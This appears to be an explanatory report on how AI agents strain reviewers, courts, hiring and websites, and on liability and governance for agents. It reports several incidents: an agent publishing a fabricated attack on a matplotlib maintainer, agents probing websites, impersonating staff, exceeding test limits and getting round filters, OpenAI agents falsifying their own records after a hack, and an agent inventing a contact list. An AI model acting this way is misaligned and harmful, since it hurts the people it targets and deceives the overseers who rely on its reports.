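In June 2025, the technology chief of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured by the number of code changes each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company also had more developers by then, so the total number of changes was 3.1 times as high.

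A colleague normally reviews each change before it goes into the product. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many changes to review. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but the number they approved without a comment roughly doubled.

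People at the company reviewed more code changes than before, but they also let many more through without review. In early 2025, they reviewed 89 of every 100 changes and skipped 11. By April 2026, there were about 310 changes for every 100 in early 2025, and people reviewed about 211 of them and skipped 99.

Code quality doesn't seem to have dropped suddenly. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were no more likely to lead to a quick bug fix than to a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that is getting harder to maintain. The company was also unusually favourable for AI use, with no limit on what developers could spend on it.

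Volunteers who maintain open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse) have fewer ways to add capacity. In a project called Glasswing, Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for security flaws. Five months after Glasswing began, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws across 113 projects in Anthropic's ledger of findings.

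Careful fixes take time, but some reports were also wrong or duplicates. According to VulnCheck, the ledger contains more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received five reports and had to investigate them all to find one real security flaw. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

Organisations with paid security teams seem to have benefited more. Anthropic reports that one release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic sells the model, so it has an interest in publicising such examples, but they are plausible. Even an overworked volunteer is better off getting a report from Anthropic than not knowing about a flaw that an attacker has found.

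### Courts, hiring and public consultations

Outside software, much of the trouble comes from people sending text that AI wrote for them, but some of the problems predate language models. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student submitted over 7.7 million using ordinary automated software. Language models make such campaigns harder to detect because they can word every comment differently.

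AI has made written job applications less informative. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications on the hiring website Freelancer.com. Before language models were available, employers would pay more for workers who tailored their applications to the job, but afterwards they would not. In a simulated market where written applications reveal nothing about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This harm can occur even if the number of applications doesn't rise, and it doesn't require agents, since a person can paste a job description into a chatbot.

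In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The opposing lawyers and the court had to look for cases that didn't exist. Here too, people rather than autonomous agents requested the text and filed it.

Agents that could prepare, submit and follow up a case would reduce the effort much further. Some of the extra work for a court would be desirable, because its purpose is to hear both sides. Tenants who can't afford a lawyer often lose without presenting a defence. An agent could help them gather their receipts and file an answer on time, though each answer might mean another hearing.

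### Agents that deal with strangers

Agents that run unattended can also affect outsiders in ways that no person chose. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. People had sent the project many poor contributions copied from AI tools, so it required every submission to involve a person who understood the code. In February 2026, Shambaugh closed a submission from an agent called MJ Rathbun.

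The agent then published an attack on Shambaugh, as Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. It had searched the web for personal information and gone through Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy. Its post accused Shambaugh of prejudice and fear of competition, and presented invented details as facts. The agent later apologised, but kept submitting code to other projects. One commenter on Shambaugh's account points out that matplotlib had left the task open for new contributors to learn from. If an agent had done the task, matplotlib would have had the code, but no new contributor would have learned from writing it.

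It isn't clear how independently the agent acted. Shambaugh thought that it had probably written the post without being told to. According to Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a summary of a later post, the operator came forward anonymously and described a setup with minimal supervision. That supports Shambaugh's view, but an operator who wants to avoid blame has a reason to say this. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* warns that people are overhyping such agents, citing the human activity on Moltbook. Whoever chose to publish the attack, an agent made it easy to research and write, and Shambaugh had to deal with it after rejecting one piece of code.

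Agents can also send institutions a great many requests. On 17 June 2026, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, found these requests in the records of a Portuguese web archive, which the agents had used to send them. The agents were apparently trying to answer a question about school counsellors and race-related bullying in four states, taken from a Google test of web research. In one request, they included code meant to get past the website's filters, but it failed. The department noticed no effect on its services.

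More than 10,000 of these requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", which suggests that OpenAI's agents sent them. Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI had told over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

Safety tests of agents have also affected outsiders. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (November 2026) describes three events that October, during an outside evaluation involving a company called Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but got no private data. In another set of tests, the British government's AI Security Institute found that agents went beyond the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs.

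None of these government or Epoch cases is known to have caused serious harm, unlike the break-in at Hugging Face. We also can't infer from them how often ordinary customers' agents behave this way, because many of the agents were being tested. But the school statistics show how much traffic agents can create in answering a question for which a person might have opened a few dozen pages.

### Can a website refuse an agent?

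Many agents visit a website because a customer has asked them to, but the website's owner may still not want them there. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose agent can shop for the user. According to a court description quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), when a user asks for an item on Amazon, the agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the site.

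Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that made Amazon's advertising less effective. On 9 March 2026, a federal judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon after finding "strong evidence" that the company had broken the law, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended the ban while it considered the case.

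On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court considered the user, not Perplexity, to be accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal law or a similar Californian one. The court sent the case back to the lower court. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that it left its ruling in place on 10 September. Perplexity's agent can therefore keep shopping on Amazon for its users while the case continues.

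The court also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). An agent can compare products without being distracted by adverts, and it could help someone who can't see the screen or use a mouse. If every large shop could bar such agents, customers might have to use each shop's own assistant, which works for the seller.

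When Amazon lost its injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping agent, the court ruled on two anti-hacking laws at an early stage of one case. Websites can still try to block agents by technical means or rely on other legal claims. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that no statute lets retailers and publishers bar agent traffic. The ruling also depends on a user directing the agent, so an agent that chooses its own tasks, as MJ Rathbun may have done, would be a harder case.

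### Can institutions respond with their own agents?

Agents can check work that other agents submit, as the software company's automated reviewers did. Suppose the office in the queue example now receives 900 cases a day, and agents decide the 810 easiest, leaving 90 for its staff. If only 2% of the people in those 810 cases appeal to a person, the staff get about 16 more cases, or 106 a day, which is more than they can handle, and the backlog grows again. The office could make appeals harder, but then people whom the agents had wrongly refused would have no remedy.

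The quality of the decisions also depends on how much the checkers' mistakes overlap. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Of the points that only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. But pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of people. Three AI reviewers also missed more than half of the specific criticisms that a human panel made. The paper recommends adding AI reviewers to a human panel, not replacing the panel.

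*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed participants in a trial of AI peer review at AAAI-26, an AI conference. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Participants rated them as more thorough than human reviews, but 49% said the AI had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said an AI review had changed their opinion of a paper.

These studies tested AI reviewers on papers that authors had mostly written to persuade people. Once authors know that an agent will decide, they can have their own agents revise a paper until a similar AI reviewer stops objecting. Repeated attempts can also defeat an accurate checker. If it wrongly accepts 1% of bad applications, and someone submits 100 versions with independent results, at least one gets through 63% of the time. Limiting each person to one application would prevent this, but the institution would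 need to know which agents work for the same person.

Kostakos expects that AI will eventually both write and review academic papers, and proposes that reviewers should mostly ignore the writing. Other institutions could also rely less on text. An employer could watch applicants do a short piece of work, and a software project could ask a new contributor to explain a change in a live conversation. Both take up staff time, so they suit a shortlist better than the first round. Requiring a small deposit would reduce the number of applications and take less staff time, but it would keep out some of the poorest applicants. For a grant that depends on income, the government may already have the records it needs to pay everyone who qualifies without asking for a form.

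## Who answers for an agent, and who can govern many?

When an agent causes harm, the people it hurt need to know who should pay, and someone needs the power to stop it happening again. The victims can't sue the agent, because the law doesn't recognise it as a person, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies behind it. If one company runs every agent involved, it can usually work out what happened and change its software. When agents from different companies interact on the open internet, there may be no one who has all the records or the authority to stop every agent.

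### One purchase and four parties

Suppose a clinic uses a purchasing agent to buy server hardware. A software company runs the agent, which uses another developer's model. The clinic's manager sets a spending limit of $20,000, and the agent negotiates with a seller's agent in an online marketplace for several days. Partway through, the manager realizes the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the settings. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to pay $18,000. Reid and colleagues describe a similar mistake at a company that runs its own purchasing agent.

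The manager had authorised a purchase of this size and then withdrawn the authority, but the seller had no way to know it had been withdrawn. A business sometimes has to honour a deal that its human representative had no authority to make, if the business led the other side to believe the representative had that authority. It isn't settled how far such rules extend to AI agents, and Reid and colleagues leave the question to legal scholars.

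The software company was best placed to prevent the mistake, because its harness could have checked the limit again just before the agent committed to the deal. The manager could have asked to approve the final price. The marketplace could have required a cooling-off period, and the seller's agent could have asked for proof of the current limit. The model's developer could have done least, because the agent's context still contained the old limit and even a perfectly obedient model would have made the same purchase.

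If the clinic refuses to pay, the seller could sue it for the price. The clinic could then try to get the money back from the software company, although their contract may limit how much it can recover. A claim against the developer looks weak. In practice, Reid and colleagues expect a buyer like the clinic to rely on the marketplace's dispute process.

Changing one detail can change who is responsible. If the seller's agent had used prompt injection to make the clinic's agent ignore its limit, the seller would be the obvious party to sue. If the model had read the right limit and exceeded it anyway, the developer would be easier to blame, but the software company could still have set the harness to reject any payment above the limit. Telling these cases apart requires a record of what the agent had read when it agreed to the price.

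### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues examine four practices that become harder as agents cross organisational boundaries. Attribution means finding out which agent caused an outcome and whom it was acting for. Authorisation means making sure each agent has a mandate from a principal. Oversight means that people can follow what agents do and step in. Evaluation means checking that the whole system is fit for its purpose. The table shows the main difficulty for each practice at three tiers, which differ in how much governance the agents share.

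| Practice | One organisation governs every agent | Several organisations share agreed rules | Nobody governs the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Many agents may have contributed to one outcome | Each organisation holds only part of the record | Some agents have no identity that others can check |
| Authorisation | One agent may misuse another's permissions | A change in permissions may arrive too late | Nobody can order every agent to stop |
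| Oversight | Agents act faster than staff can review | Each organisation sees only its own agents | Agents may drift into messages people can't read |
| Evaluation | Safe agents may fail when combined | Nobody can test the whole system alone | Strangers' agents may behave differently in tests |

Even a company that controls every agent can struggle to decide which one to blame. Reid and colleagues give an example from the AI Village, where an organisation called Sage runs agents from several developers in a shared environment. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one, running on OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked another agent, running on Claude Sonnet, to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a suitable name. The others took the file as proof that the list existed, and the group searched for it for four days while people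 told them it wasn't real. A log of these steps isn't enough to determine how to divide the blame between the agent that invented the list and the one that made the file.

Permissions can also fail inside one company. Suppose an agent that isn't allowed to read salary records asks the payroll agent for one, and the payroll agent assumes the request is legitimate. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The company can reduce the risk by checking the original principal's permission at every sensitive step and by giving each sub-agent only the permissions its task needs. It should also give sub-agents a time limit, because they may keep running after the agent that started them has stopped.

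The company's staff are unlikely to keep up with everything the agents do, but the company can measure how far they fall behind. Reid and colleagues suggest adding known errors to the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the reviewers miss too many, the company can slow the agents down. It can also copy the whole system into an isolated environment and test what happens when a tool fails or a message arrives late.

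The clinic's purchase belongs in the middle tier, because both sides had accepted the marketplace's rules. The clinic can't inspect the seller's records, and no participant can see the whole market. For example, suppose one insurer cuts its price slightly and thousands of customers' agents switch to it at once. The insurer raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest insurer, which then raises its price too. Each agent has found its customer a good deal, but only the marketplace can see the mass switching and pause it. An insurer can't test for this alone, because it doesn't have the other insurers' agents. It could guess how those agents behave, or the insurers could agree to test their agents together.

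In an open setting, no marketplace sets rules, and Reid and colleagues advise companies to treat every unknown agent as potentially hostile. Companies already give their customer-facing agents narrow jobs, which limits the harm a hostile agent can make them do. An agent with broader powers would need voluntary standards to help it decide which agents to trust. Testing other companies' agents isn't enough to decide this, because although one success proves that an agent can do something, repeated failures don't prove that it can't, since its owner may be hiding the ability.

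A company only partly controls which tier it enters. Reid and colleagues say it enters a tier by choosing where to deploy its agents, but customers can also move it into the open tier without asking, by sending their own agents to a service built for people.

### Identifying an agent and its owner

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare training an agent well to training a driver well. They argue that agents will also need equivalents of the traffic lights and licence plates that roads need.

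An agent identifier would be a unique code for one instance. If the instance started sub-agents, the code could link their actions back to it. Existing substitutes are more limited. A website can recognise an agent by the account it logs in with, but that login doesn't identify the agent on other websites. Agents can also add identifying markers to their web requests, but their owners decide whether they do. An identifier wouldn't show that an agent is honest, and criminals could steal one. If a log of the websites agents visit leaked, attackers could plant prompt injections on the sites a particular person's agent uses.

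An identifier has to lead to a person or company before anyone can be held responsible for what an agent does. Banks already check their customers' identities, so investigators can trace an agent that pays through a bank account. Agents that deal directly with each other have no comparable system. The owner's name wouldn't have to be public, because an intermediary could hold it and reveal it for a legal claim, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. But the intermediary's records could leak, and the threat of exposure might deter whistleblowers.

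The technical standards for such credentials are ready, according to Reid and colleagues, but no widely trusted organisation issues them to agents. Let's Encrypt solved a similar problem for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically, and almost every website now has one. Commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents, but people who run agents on their own computers have no comparable issuer. They could lose access if websites started to require credentials.

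*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents without registering them all in advance. An investigator places distinctive text, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the company that supplies the agent searches its records for that text. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly in tests where nobody tried to evade them. More robust ones survived paraphrasing, and agents that filtered them out became worse at their tasks. But the supplier has to keep searchable records of what its customers' agents read, which is a considerable loss of privacy. The method also wouldn't help trace an agent whose owner runs an open model at home.

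### Proving authority and keeping records

A credential could also prove what an agent may do, such as spend up to $10,000 for the clinic. But credentials are hard to withdraw, because without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check one, nobody can reliably announce that it is no longer valid. Current systems therefore make credentials expire quickly. If the clinic's agent had needed a new one every hour, the $20,000 limit would have lapsed long before the deal. Reid and colleagues warn that this works less well for long-running agents, because someone has to keep reissuing their credentials.

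Other certificates could describe an agent's tools, how closely people supervise it or how it handles private data. A certificate's reliability depends on the organisation that checks it. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

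Many companies already keep activity records. In a shared marketplace, each company could sign its agents' records so that nobody could change them later without being detected. A signed record can still be false, because the signature proves only that the company committed itself to that version. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, falsified some of their own records. A full record of the clinic's negotiation would also reveal the highest price it was willing to pay, so the clinic wouldn't want the seller to read it.

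### Reversing actions and making payments

A mistake is easiest to reverse when it happened inside one company, which can restore an old copy of a database. Between companies, a cooling-off period would let the clinic cancel before the seller shipped anything. The seller would have to wait for its money, and some buyers might abuse the delay by ordering from several sellers and cancelling all but one. A cooling-off period cannot undo a leak once another company's agent has read the data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judges that infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour by agents is less mature.

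Payments are further along. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026, and Reid and colleagues report that Visa and Stripe have introduced similar systems. With Agent Pay, the shop and both banks can tell that an agent, not the cardholder, made the purchase. This shows that the cardholder allowed an agent to pay, but not that they wanted this item at this price. The scheme could also exclude agents whose makers haven't joined.

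Websites could also give agents a separate entrance. If a malicious instruction started spreading between agents, a website could close that entrance while people kept using the ordinary pages. Chan and colleagues think it may be important to build such entrances soon, because agents have less reason to use them once they can use the ordinary pages. But a website could also use a separate entrance to shut out competitors' agents, as Perplexity accused Amazon of wanting to do.

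### Guidance and law

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The country's digital ministry describes it as the first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents (MDDI, 2026). Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, reports that a May update added best practices and case studies, including some on multi-agent systems and agents from other companies. Reid and colleagues cite the framework when they advise companies to give each agent its own identity instead of an employee's login. If the software company had followed this advice, the clinic might have traced its mistake more easily, but the framework is only guidance and doesn't give the clinic a right to compensation.

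NIST, the US standards agency, announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. It began by asking for public comments. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it also planned listening sessions with people from finance, health care and education, and published a concept paper on identity and authorisation. The clinic's seller had no way to check either of these, so a widely used standard could have prevented the dispute.

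The EU AI Act is binding, but it covers AI systems in general and has no separate category for agents. A company's duties depend mainly on what a system is for and on whether the company provides it or uses it. For example, the rules for an agent that screens job applicants are much stricter than those for one that buys servers. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and Chan and colleagues suggest that identifiers could help with this. In the clinic's case, two agents negotiated, so there was no person to tell. The Act leaves it to contracts and national law to settle who pays for a bad purchase.

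### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. This case is simpler than the clinic's in one respect, because OpenAI trained the models, ran the agents and designed the tests. On authorisation, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED notes that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not "to leave the building".

California is suing OpenAI under laws that aren't specific to AI. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of unfair business practices and calls it a public nuisance. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public shouldn't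 have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money that people and organisations lost, and pay penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total at most $200,000, though it could count violations in other ways, such as one for each person misled. The other demands could cost OpenAI far more. They include giving up any profits from the practices, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

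The case supports the view that existing law can apply to a developer, but the court hasn't yet ruled on the claims. It also shows how much an investigation can depend on the company under investigation. KQED reports that Hugging Face had stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena in August, and the California Attorney General's Office announced another at the end of September in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and heavily summarised incident reports. If the attacker had been an anonymous agent on someone's home computer, the states might not have known whom to subpoena.

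### Is existing liability enough?

One could argue that ordinary liability already gives companies the right incentives. Every agent has a developer and a deployer, and they know more about its risks than a regulator does. If they have to pay for the harm it causes, they will look for the cheapest way to prevent it, whether that is a better model, a lower spending limit or a human check. Courts can apply old principles to new cases without setting technical standards too early, and small developers don't need anyone's permission to start.

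Liability works only if victims can find the company responsible. Suppose a precaution costs a company $2,000 a year and removes a 5% annual chance of causing $100,000 of damage to other people. The precaution prevents $5,000 of damage a year on average, so it is worth taking, and a company that expects to pay for all the damage will take it. But if victims can trace the damage to the company only 30% of the time, the company expects to pay $1,500 a year and saves money by skipping the precaution. Better identifiers and records would make liability more effective, so people who prefer liability to regulation have a good reason to support them.

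Liability works less well when many people each contribute a little to the harm. Suppose assistants reserve every table in town, and one restaurant loses $5,000 as a result. If 10,000 people's assistants contributed equally, each person's share is 50 cents, far too little to sue over. The restaurant could sue the assistants' makers instead, but there may be a dozen of them, and each could reply that its assistant did nothing unusual. If a booking website could link assistants to their users, it could solve the problem much more cheaply by limiting each person to one table at a time.

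Speed is another reason to govern the system as a whole. In the 2010 flash crash, to which automated trading seems to have contributed, US shares temporarily lost roughly $1 trillion in value. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to pause trading during such crashes without first deciding who is at fault. A lawsuit would come months too late. But nobody runs the open internet the way an exchange runs a stock market. Reid and colleagues point out that a halt would have to cover many platforms, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for interrupting everyone else's business.

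Governing whole systems also burdens people whose agents do no harm. Someone would have to monitor many private transactions, and large companies could write standards that suit their own products. A badly designed standard might be hard to replace once everyone relied on it. But Reid and colleagues argue that shared infrastructure is cheaper to build now than after large populations of agents depend on something else. It seems sensible to start in marketplaces and payment networks, which already have an operator and rules, and to rely on liability for disputes like the clinic's. That would leave a gap in open settings, where a harm may have no main contributor to sue and no operator to intervene.

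Some of the missing knowledge is technical. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) acknowledges that researchers lack tools to predict, measure and monitor sudden changes in the behaviour of large groups of agents. In June 2026, the company and several partners, including Schmidt Sciences and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, announced a fund of up to $10 million. The fund will support research on realistic test environments, the behaviour of networks of agents, infrastructure such as identity and reputation systems, and ways to monitor agents and limit collective harm.

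Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* describes grants of up to $300,000 and up to $1 million, so the $10 million fund could pay for ten of the largest projects. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem and used several million dollars' worth of computing in a few days. Researchers who want to study groups that large will probably need cheaper models, or access to records from companies that already run such groups.
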